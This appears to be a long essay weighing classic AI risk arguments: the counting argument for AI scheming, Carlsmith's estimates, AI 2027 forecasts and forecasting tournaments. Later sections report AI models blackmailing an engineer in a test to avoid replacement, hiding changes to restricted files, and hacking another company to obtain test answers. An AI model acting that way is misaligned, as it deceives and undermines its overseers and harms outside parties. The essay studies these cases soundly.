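Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, raised similar doubts in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Arguments like Bostrom's had already influenced many careers and millions of dollars in donations. Garfinkel supported more work on AI safety, but he wanted a much better analysis of the arguments before he would urge people in other good jobs to switch to the field.

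Carlsmith accepts that the main argument has drifted somewhat, but says that for him and many people he knows, the basic idea about powerful agents with the wrong goals has been fairly constant. He doesn't think this idea requires a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If he is right, critics refuted only one version of the argument.

Losing the premise should still have lowered some people's estimates. Suppose someone gave a sudden jump a 20% chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 30% with a jump and 5% without one. Their total risk estimate would be 10%, and it would fall to 5% if they became certain that there would be no jump. Another of Adamczewski's readers pointed out that many people who worried about a jump thought it was unlikely, so they had less to retract than their critics supposed.

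### Carlsmith's changing estimate

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% when he released his report in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note saying it had risen above 10%. The note gives no reason. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This statement has no deadline and isn't tied to the six premises, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures.

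Carlsmith explained in 2025 why he had become more pessimistic. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligent AI safely, which he describes as getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. Developers would be lucky if they didn't need big scientific advances in a short time. Otherwise they would have to rely on AI systems that they barely understand, whose work they can't easily check, and which might be working against them. The developers would also be competing with each other and could not try again after a fatal mistake. Carlsmith was leaving to join Anthropic, one of the companies building this technology, and he wrote that no company had an adequate plan.

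Small changes to the premises are enough to move the estimate from 5% to 10%. Raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the result. Carlsmith had also said in 2021 that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

A revised estimate doesn't show that the original was a mistake. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on Monday and 60% on Tuesday may have been right both times if a storm changed direction overnight. Carlsmith's original estimate was flawed if the evidence available in 2021 already supported 10%, but reasonable if the difference came from later events. His 2025 explanation suggests some of both, since he mentions competitive pressure but attributes the change mostly to thinking the problem through in more detail.

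### The counting argument for scheming

The longest-running dispute concerns the argument that an AI might perform well in training only because this will help it gain power later. Many people consider the argument flawed, but others still defend it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) puts the chance of this behavior at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train an AI that is somewhat better than people, pursues goals coherently and understands that it is in training.

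One reason to expect scheming is that so many goals could lead to it. An AI that wanted to make paperclips, prove theorems or survive forever could reason that its developers would change its goals if it misbehaved, so it should behave well for now. By contrast, an AI that isn't scheming must have a fairly specific goal to do well in training. What Carlsmith calls the counting argument goes like this:

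1. AIs that do well in training without scheming need fairly specific goals.
2. Schemers can do well in training with almost any long-term goal.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that do well in training.
4. Other things being equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not rely on this version and prefers one he calls "hazy". It holds that since there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids schemers. He admits that this is "not especially principled". He also gives reasons why training might avoid schemers. A schemer has to do extra reasoning about how to behave and when to rebel, which could hurt its performance. Before an AI understands that it is in training, a harmful goal will often lead it to make mistakes, which training will correct.

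### The parallel argument about memorising

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A neural network that has learned a general rule must give the right answers to questions it hasn't seen, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers. Many more possible networks therefore memorise than generalise, so by this argument training should nearly always produce a network that memorises.

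Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible addition problems and 19,999 possible answers. The network trains on only 992 of the problems, so it could get all of those right and still give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the others. Nearly all of the possible combinations of answers are useless for addition. Yet real networks learn to add, and larger networks usually generalise at least as well as smaller ones, although they can represent more of the useless combinations.

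Belrose and Pope cite work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced these bad networks by training them to do well on the training examples and badly on everything else. The networks scored almost perfectly in training and no better than chance on new examples. Many were close to the good networks that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training avoids them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. These probabilities depend on how someone divides the possibilities. An event has a 50% chance if the options are that it happens or it doesn't, but a much smaller chance if someone lists ten ways for it not to happen. Belrose and Pope also object to imagining an AI's goal as a separate part that training fills in at random. In their view, training shapes behaviour,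 and a goal is mostly a way of describing that behaviour.

The parallel argument is a strong objection to the four-step version, because both arguments infer what training will produce from a count of possibilities. Belrose and Pope then suggest that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That doesn't follow, because the conclusion of a failed argument can still be true. Some of their other evidence points against scheming. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it saw a chance to escape. But they describe this evidence only briefly, and it is too limited to support a figure as low as 0.1%.

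Carlsmith replied that his report also contains two arguments about the path that training takes. In the first, an AI might pick up a long-term goal by accident and start scheming once it understands its situation. In the second, turning the AI into a schemer might be the easiest way for training to improve its score. Both arguments still use the idea that many goals lead to scheming, but they don't treat training as a random draw.

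He also defended the hazy version with an analogy. Suppose a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and Bob ate out on Saturday. With no other information, we can reasonably guess that he had Chinese food. Suppose Bob also had a choice of 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses last week, and played golf. Counting the options would have wrongly predicted the cinema, but that error is little evidence about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that training avoids memorising does not show that it avoids schemers, unless both depend on the same preference.

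Carlsmith is right that one failure doesn't refute the method, but counting failed badly in the case researchers can check most easily, which is a good reason to give it less weight elsewhere. A reader who gave Belrose and Pope a 50% chance of being right about everything, including their 0.1% estimate, would lower Carlsmith's 25% to about 12.6%.

### Hubinger's reply

Belrose and Pope counted functions, meaning every possible way of matching questions to answers. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, argued that they should have counted programs instead, because many different programs can compute the same function.

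For example, suppose every program is 20 bits long and a program for addition needs only 5 of them. The other 15 bits can be anything, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, programs add. A program that memorises examples and gives one particular set of arbitrary answers to everything else might need 18 bits, which leaves only four versions of it. If there are 1,000 such sets of answers, there are 4,000 programs that memorise, far fewer than the 32,768 that add. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will learn to add, as real networks do.

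Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said that his own counting arguments for scheming had always been about something closer to programs. One critic doubted this because Hubinger had said in a talk that only one AI of a certain well-behaved type was possible, which would make no sense if he was counting programs. Hubinger answered that he had been simplifying for an audience.

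The reply supports the idea of counting but doesn't produce a usable count. In the small example, 10,000 sets of arbitrary answers would give 40,000 programs that memorise, which would reverse the prediction. Hubinger himself says that researchers don't understand the possible settings of a neural network well enough to count them effectively. Turner took this as a reason to reject the argument, since nobody could have done the counting it requires.

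It is also unclear whether counting programs favours schemers. Carlsmith explains that Hubinger measures an AI's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down its algorithm. A schemer can have a very simple goal, which saves some code. But any capable AI needs to understand ideas like honesty and human values, so a schemer saves only the code that would make one of those ideas its goal. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning is substantially larger than this saving.

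### Where the counting dispute stands in 2026

People were still arguing about Belrose and Pope's essay well after its release. On the forum LessWrong, one reviewer reluctantly scored it +9 for its main point, then cut the score to +1 after reading a comment by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argued that counting possibilities is equivalent to preferring simple ones, because a simple program leaves more bits free to vary. He concluded that neither implies that networks will memorise. He added that an AI capable of scheming could behave well in training whatever its goal, so its behaviour there can't be used to tell the goals apart.

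The reviewer still had doubts, and gave the example of a video game agent whose developers wanted it to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training rounds fixed the problem. If almost any goal could fit the training data, such a small change should not have been enough. But this agent was far too simple to scheme. The disagreement is largely about whether evidence from systems that can't scheme applies to systems that can.

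*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, compares the problem to a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random straight line from one side of the circle to the other. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

| How to choose the line | Chance that it is longer |
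|---|---|
| Pick its two ends at random on the edge of the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Pick its midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

The correct answer depends on how the line is chosen. Similarly, the share of possible AIs that are dangerous depends on how one describes the possibilities, and only knowledge of the training process can settle which description to use. The essay's author thinks counting provides some evidence, contrary to Belrose and Pope, but gives it less weight the further it is from how developers actually train AI.

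A commenter answered that friendly goals are a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable description. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. He or she replied that most possible sets of DNA for an animal as clever as a mouse would produce something without legs, yet evolution has produced many clever animals with legs. This is a good reply to someone who treats the tiny share as the probability of a friendly AI, but it doesn't show that training will select friendliness as reliably as evolution selected legs.

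In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the critic SE Gyges argues that MIRI's whole case for near-certain extinction centres on a counting argument. He compares it to the creationist claim that a working protein could never arise by chance. Developers search from existing AI systems, using data that people wrote, rather than drawing minds at random. His criticism most weakens claims that a good outcome is "vanishingly unlikely". It hardly affects a 5% or 10% estimate of the risk, because a search that usually finds good systems can still sometimes find a dangerous one.

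By 2026, both sides had rejected the version that counts functions, but they still disagreed about the hazy version and the version that counts programs. Carlsmith never endorsed the rejected version, so its failure does not count as an error in his estimate.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI could become superhuman within a few years. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Eli Lifland and others also built a model to estimate when AI would be able to do the work of the best software engineers faster and more cheaply. One of the model's methods extended a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people.

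In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long criticism of the model. One target was an assumption, used in a large share of the model's runs, that each doubling of the task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The task length therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whether it starts at one second or one hour. Titotal objected that little evidence supported this curve, and that the curve made the forecast depend far too little on how capable AI already was.

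Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, including that a graph the team had shared did not match the model's actual curve, and the team made corrections. He still defended growth that speeds up over time, partly because an AI that could complete tasks of any length would by definition have reached infinity. That is a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but not a basis for estimating when or how sharply.

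The group moved its dates later during 2025. When the story came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median estimate of about 2028 for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. By November his estimate was around 2030. In December the group released a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than the old one did, mainly because the group assumed that partly automated research would speed up progress less. The later dates aren't necessarily more accurate, since the new model could be wrong too.

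A faulty timelines model also has a limited effect on the case for AI risk, because it mainly concerns when powerful AI will arrive, which is part of Carlsmith's first premise. A three-year delay would hardly change a forecast that runs to 2070, but it would matter much more to someone who expects a catastrophe because there will be too little time to prepare.

### Why these cases do not give an error rate

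The table shows how hard it is to turn these cases into a count of flawed AI risk arguments.

| Case | What happened | Does it count as a flawed AI risk argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's case for building AI quickly | Author admitted an error | No, because the argument was reassuring |
| Turner's use of the power-seeking theorem | Author admitted an error | Yes, although the proof is correct |
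| The sudden jump in ability | Some researchers dropped the premise | Only for versions that need a jump |
| Carlsmith's 5% | Author changed the number | Only if the evidence in 2021 already supported a higher one |
| The counting argument for scheming | Critics allege an error, and defenders partly deny it | Yes for the version that counts functions, disputed for the others |
| The *AI 2027* timelines model | Authors admitted some errors and changed the dates | Partly, but it forecasts a date and not a catastrophe |

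This section contains one flawed argument by a strict count and five by a loose one. Calculating an error rate also requires the total number of AI risk arguments, but nobody has a list of them. The rate would be 0.2% to 1% if there are 500 arguments, and 2% to 10% if there are 50. It is unclear how to make such a list, because the same argument can appear in a book, a report and many forum posts with slightly different premises.

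No institution can retract an AI risk argument, so it counts as withdrawn only if its author says so. Authors have little reason to do so, and many stop using an argument they no longer believe without saying so publicly. Others may have died, changed careers or never read the criticism.

Counting only admitted errors makes candid authors look worse than stubborn ones. Suppose two groups each publish 100 arguments, of which 30 are flawed. One group admits 20 of its errors and the other admits two. Their apparent error rates are 20% and 2%, although the true rate for both is 30%. The candid group may be more reliable in future, because its members have stopped relying on most of their bad arguments. Turner's admission and Carlsmith's dated note are easy to find because both men chose to publish them.

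### When a conclusion outlives its arguments

People who give up one argument for AI risk often still believe in the risk. They may have other good reasons, or they may be looking for new reasons to keep believing. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Wei Dai, who has taken part in these discussions since the early days, debated which explanation fits the field.

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019), written after a conference, lists at least six different arguments that people gave for working on AI safety. Ngo had previously thought of them as parts of a single idea. He wrote that when people keep a conclusion but change their reasons for it, this is a warning sign of motivated cognition (reasoning towards what one already wants to believe), especially when the belief matters to their social group.

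Dai thought this was unfair to the field's founders, because many of the supposedly new arguments had been around from the start but nobody had written them up clearly or emphasised them. For example, some early researchers, including Dai, already worried that competition between several groups building AI could lead to a bad outcome. Ngo apologised, reworded the passage to refer to the field as a whole, and called the evidence weak.

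Ngo then offered three explanations for the change. New people might have joined the field because of the old arguments, rejected them and come up with others. The original proponents might have changed their minds. Or they might have kept roughly the same beliefs and changed only what they emphasised. Ngo thought that either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai replied that some of this happens in every important field, so it counts as evidence only if there is more of it than one would expect. Ngo answered that he had found more than he expected, and that this had lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

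Both of them have a point, as an example shows. Suppose reasons shift this much in 60% of fields whose main conclusion is true and in 80% of fields whose main conclusion is false. Someone who was 50% confident in a field's main conclusion should lower their confidence to about 43% after seeing such a shift. If the shift is equally common in both kinds of field, as Dai's reply suggests it might be, their confidence shouldn't change. Nobody has measured either percentage, but young fields revise their arguments so often that the difference is probably small.

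Ngo also supported the more charitable explanation with an example he credited to Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have given at least four different reasons to worry about such weapons, and the worry would have been right even though some of the reasons would look silly today. But this example is persuasive mainly because everyone knows how it turned out. People worried about something harmless could have had just as many reasons.

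A better test is how people respond when one of their arguments fails. Someone with several independent reasons should become somewhat less confident, while someone who is protecting a belief may not change at all. Yudkowsky reversed his position completely, though this was before he became known for warning about AI. Turner became more optimistic. Christiano and Grace dropped the sudden jump from the argument and reached a more modest conclusion. Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he would have an important reason to lower his overall estimate of the risk if every argument for scheming turned out to be bogus. These cases fit the charitable explanation better.

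These cases are also the most likely to leave a public record, since people who protect a belief seldom announce it. People who found the original arguments unconvincing probably never joined the field, so those in it will tend to accept the conclusion even if the arguments are revised or withdrawn. This can happen even if they all reason honestly.

Ngo has since come to regard most of the six arguments as parts of one core argument, that people are creating something like a second intelligent species and might lose control to it. He no longer counts another of the six as an AI safety problem. If he is right, the reasons changed less than he thought in 2019, which weakens the suspicion of motivated cognition. The conclusion would then also have fewer independent supports than the list suggested, so a flaw in the core argument would weaken several of the listed arguments at once.

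## How early arguments compare with the AI that was built

People who wrote about AI risk before 2015 could not test their arguments, because nobody had built the systems they had in mind. Some of those systems now exist, at least in part, so readers can compare what an author expected with what companies built, without waiting for the author to admit a mistake.

### An AI model's grades for four early sources

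In the summer of 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, gave four sources from before 2015 to Anthropic's model Claude. He asked Claude how accurate or prescient each one seemed, and which of its claims were most clearly false. The table gives his summaries of its answers.

| Source | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk (drafted 2006) | Mostly right about the shape of the problem, mostly wrong about the shape of the technology |
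| Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) | Some of the predicted behaviour has appeared, in systems unlike the ones he expected |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (drafted 2013) | Mostly right about the shape of the problem, mostly wrong about the shape of the technology |
| A 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and three others | Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient person there |

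The "shape of the problem" is roughly the idea that a capable AI could pursue a goal in ways its developers never wanted. The "shape of the technology" is how such an AI would work. For example, the early MIRI paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* predicted that an advanced AI would score outcomes with an explicit formula called a utility function. Companies instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing, and nobody can point to a formula inside them that specifies their goals.

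This is weak evidence. Muehlhauser chose the sources, took part in one of them (a 2013 conversation), and says he has not checked the gradings, although he did ask the model to look for its own mistakes. Dario Amodei, who also took part in that conversation, now runs the company that makes Claude. The choice of sources matters because people mostly remember old warnings that still look good. If 40 people had each written a vague warning with a one in ten chance of looking prescient by 2026, about four of the warnings would look prescient by luck.

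Hindsight also affects the result. Muehlhauser did the exercise just after an incident that resembled some of the old predictions, so the resemblance was already on his mind. A fairer test would use a random sample of old documents, reword every prediction so that it is clearly true or false, and hide the source from the graders.

Even if every claim were graded correctly, the overall verdict would depend on which claims count most. A document might make twelve claims about how AI works and get three right, then make eight about what could go wrong and get six right. Its error rate would be 75% on the first group, 25% on the second and 55% overall. A reader who wants to know how AI works would therefore find the document much less reliable than a reader who wants to know what could go wrong.

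### Bostrom on reinforcement learning

One of the clearest failures is the sentence "Reinforcement learning therefore looks unpromising" in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom was discussing how to give an AI the right values, not how to make it capable. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 20*, the same chapter also covers writing the values out by hand and breeding AIs by artificial selection. He expected reinforcement learning to produce reward maximisers, and thought a more intelligent one would tend to take control of the reward signal instead of doing its job, which researchers call wireheading.

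*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also warns about wireheading, and adds that reinforcement learners might never become superintelligent, because they have no model of themselves and so can't protect or improve their own hardware.

Companies later used reinforcement learning to align AI, a use that Bostrom had doubted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Turner, who disputes that reward-trained systems generally seek reward, calls reinforcement learning the best current tool for aligning AI. He thinks that GPT-4 as we know it would not exist without RLHF, and that Bostrom had the promising and unpromising methods reversed.

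Bostrom's defenders reply that the reinforcement learning he rejected was different from RLHF. The term used to mean that a system acts in a world and receives rewards from it, whereas in RLHF the reward comes from human opinions about text. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* quotes David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, who make a similar distinction and say that RLHF bypassed some of the method's core concepts. This defence is reasonable for early chatbots but weaker for later models such as OpenAI's o3, which were also trained on whether they got things like mathematics problems right, and which people still find useful.

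Bostrom's view contains at least three claims, and someone counting errors could record none, one or two. The claim that reinforcement learning would be little help in giving AI useful values is wrong for the systems built so far. The claim that reinforcement learning typically creates reward maximisers has little support, but it is hard to test because a system that wants reward will usually do the same things as one that merely repeats what used to earn reward. The claim about wireheading is about what happens as systems become more intelligent, so it could still be true of AI much more capable than today's.

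Readers also disagree about whether Bostrom expected AI to misunderstand people. Some critics say the early arguments made it sound extremely hard to get a system like GPT-4 to help anyone, because human goals take so much work to specify. Defenders point out that the superintelligent AI in Bostrom's book understands what its makers meant but doesn't care. The critics' best answer is that if an AI understands human wishes while it is still weak, developers can use that understanding to set its goals. Bostrom seems to have expected the understanding to come too late for this. On that reading, GPT-4 is evidence against part of his argument, but it is not evidence about whether a much more capable AI would care what people meant.

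### Omohundro's predicted drives

Omohundro had more success with *The Basic AI Drives*. The paper argues that AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change, acquire resources and try to improve their own abilities, unless developers took care to prevent this. His example is a robot built only to play chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines and gather resources regardless of anyone's safety, because doing so would help it win more games.

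AI systems have since done some of these things, mostly in tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario where the engineer was about to replace it. The testers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the result is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes an April 2026 test in which another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, changed restricted files and then concealed the changes, although nobody had asked it to. The same model also escaped from a restricted environment, but the researchers had told it to try, so the escape is evidence about its abilities and not about its drives.

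In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to the test. Many headlines called the agents "rogue". In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward disagrees: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thinks the agents cheated while pursuing the task they had been given. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, partly agrees. He sees no sign that the system developed malicious goals of its own, but he thinks "rogue" is a fair word because hacking another company went far beyond what OpenAI intended and was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

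Woodward's point is a good answer to the headlines but not to Omohundro, whose chess robot was also only trying to do what its makers had asked. Omohundro argued that a harmless goal can lead to harmful methods, and the incident fits that argument well. It also fits the milder of Thorstad's claims about power-seeking, that intelligent agents will probably pursue things that are useful for many goals. It does not directly support Thorstad's third claim, that they would pursue those things far enough to disempower humanity. The agents were trying to get test answers, and the damage Hugging Face disclosed was limited.

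Omohundro's success is less complete than it looks. He expected self-improving systems that would come to represent their goals as a utility function, and today's models don't much resemble those systems. These models may misbehave for reasons he didn't consider, such as imitating the many stories about rogue AI in their training data, or having learned that cheating raises scores. He also predicted that AI systems would avoid fooling themselves with a fake measure of success. An agent that steals test answers has fooled itself, contrary to his prediction, if its goal was to solve the problems, but it has behaved as he expected if its goal was a high score. Because his theory can accommodate both cases, either one is weaker evidence for it.

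Suppose a reader was 50% confident in Omohundro's theory, and thought there was an 80% chance of seeing behaviour like this by 2026 if the theory was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. Seeing the behaviour should raise the reader's confidence to about 67%. If imitation and careless training made the behaviour just as likely even if the theory was wrong, both chances would be 80%, and the reader's confidence should stay at 50%.

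Reassuring predictions should also be checked against later events. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* describes o3 as dishonest and suggests that the cause was a minor training fault that companies would soon correct without new ideas. The events of 2026 involved different models, but they make that prediction look too optimistic.

### A sceptic who changed his mind

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good. He was alarmed that so many people there were talking about AI, and he wrote an article for the news site Vox arguing, in effect, that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from global poverty and animal welfare. In April 2026 he wrote that it was now extremely obvious that he had been wrong.

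Matthews says he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society, and wrong about the value of preparing for that. He does not say he was wrong to reject any particular estimate of the danger. The people he had met in 2015 disagreed with each other about how great the danger was, and still do.

He has also given up two rules of thumb. One was that if AI mattered so much, large institutions such as insurers, banks and computer science departments would already be responding. They turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. The other was a distrust of any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He still considers this kind of speculation risky, and says it sometimes went badly wrong for the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, but that it worked "shockingly well" for AI.

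In 2015 Matthews in effect put AI arguments in the reference class of speculative futurism and applied its high error rate. This gave the wrong answer about whether AI would become enormously important. The class may still have been well chosen, because even a class with a 90% error rate contains some sound arguments. But a reader who applies such a rate without examining the argument itself can dismiss one of the sound ones.

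Matthews now trusts the people who made these predictions much more than he did, although he remains very sceptical of some of their current forecasts, such as economic growth of 30% a year. His account is selective, because the attendees he names, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, are memorable partly because their bets succeeded. Matthews also now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. A commenter who had also long been a sceptic accepted that the AI safety community had been right about the pace of progress, and even too cautious, but doubted that it had done much to reduce the danger.

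### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasts with numbers and deadlines are much easier to score than essays. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events.

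AI experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about the risk from AI. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and a quarter giving 12% or more. Months of discussion and cash incentives changed few minds.

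By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
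| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better on all four questions. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that treats the questions as independent. All four measure the same surprise, that AI improved faster than almost anyone expected. A ratio of two or three to one is closer to what the evidence supports.

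The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts seem to expect rapid change in their own subjects, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the questions that experts answered in their own fields, they were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Individuals in both groups easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

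The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, but they found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk. More of the questions can be checked in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has by then affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

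More questions may not help much, because track records are poor at revealing errors about rare events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one in a million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the first forecaster scoring better on a standard scoring rule.

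The extinction question itself will never show which group forecast better. If AI causes extinction by 2100, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. If it doesn't, the result will barely favour either group, because the median superforecaster gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the median expert gave it 97%.

### Scoring *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* makes many specific predictions about the near future, and the group graded the first of them in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the scenario's descriptions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, were far behind. The scenario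 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined their results. They averaged over categories because seven of the fifteen individual predictions concerned computing power. A direct average of the predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. The descriptions were harder to grade. One was that AI would have a specification for how it should behave, but the graders admit this was already true when the scenario came out. Another was that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap was two months at most.

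FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed a more sceptical forecast to the original project, was also struck by the similarities a year later, and moved its date for superhuman programmers from 2032 to 2031. Some of the matches it found are loose. In the scenario, an AI company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the US Defense Department's attempt in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a judge blocked. Both involve hostility to people who care about safety, but a reader could hardly have predicted the Defense Department's move from the scenario.

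By November 2026, AI progress had moved ahead of the forecasts. METR, which measures what AI can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Their forecasts have been both too fast and too slow within a single year, so the new date also deserves caution.

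Other forecasts of AI progress have recently been too slow. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews forecasts its author made in January 2026. They gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, which implies about five successes by December. By mid-August AI had clearly managed two of the ten, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably managed two more, making a simple story game and producing publishable mathematics. It was still nowhere near planning a wedding. The author concludes that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, but notes that tasks which are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

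Forecasters can also be wrong in both directions at once. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The real score was 81%. The same people predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

### The claims nobody can score yet

Public scorecards have not yet graded the most alarming claims. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, lists some of the AI 2027 scenario's predictions as "Not Yet Testable". *Situational Awareness* (2026) scores the forecasts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. It lists as pending his forecasts of an explosion in AI ability between 2027 and 2029 and of superintelligence in the 2030s.

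The record so far is evidence about how fast AI improves and how it behaves along the way. Carlsmith's six premises show how much this evidence can change an estimate of the risk. If a reader is now certain that his APS systems are possible and affordable, the first premise rises from 65% to 100%, and the final estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. If the reader is also certain of the second premise, that there are strong incentives to build them, the estimate rises to 9.9%. Most of the remaining doubt is in the next three premises. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the third and fourth, since they show that developers' methods sometimes fail. But the fourth also requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and the fifth requires nearly all of humanity to lose power permanently.

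The same incidents can also support Adamczewski's more hopeful view that gradual progress lets people catch weaker systems first. The July agents were caught while the damage was small, which gave OpenAI a chance to correct the problem. A pessimist would reply that only clumsy misbehaviour gets caught, and that training a system until testers stop seeing any could teach it to hide better. To decide between these views, researchers would need to know how much misbehaviour they are missing, which they can't work out from the cases they caught.

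## Combining several fallible arguments, for and against

People who worry about AI usually have more than one reason. If one of their arguments is flawed, another might still be sound, so the error rate for a single argument doesn't apply to a conclusion that several arguments support. Ord and colleagues point out that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed.

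Their example is a 2008 analysis by Giddings and Mangano of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano argued that any such black hole would evaporate very quickly. If it didn't, it could be dangerous only if it could lose its electric charge, which appears impossible under current physics. If both arguments were wrong, either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes created by natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail.

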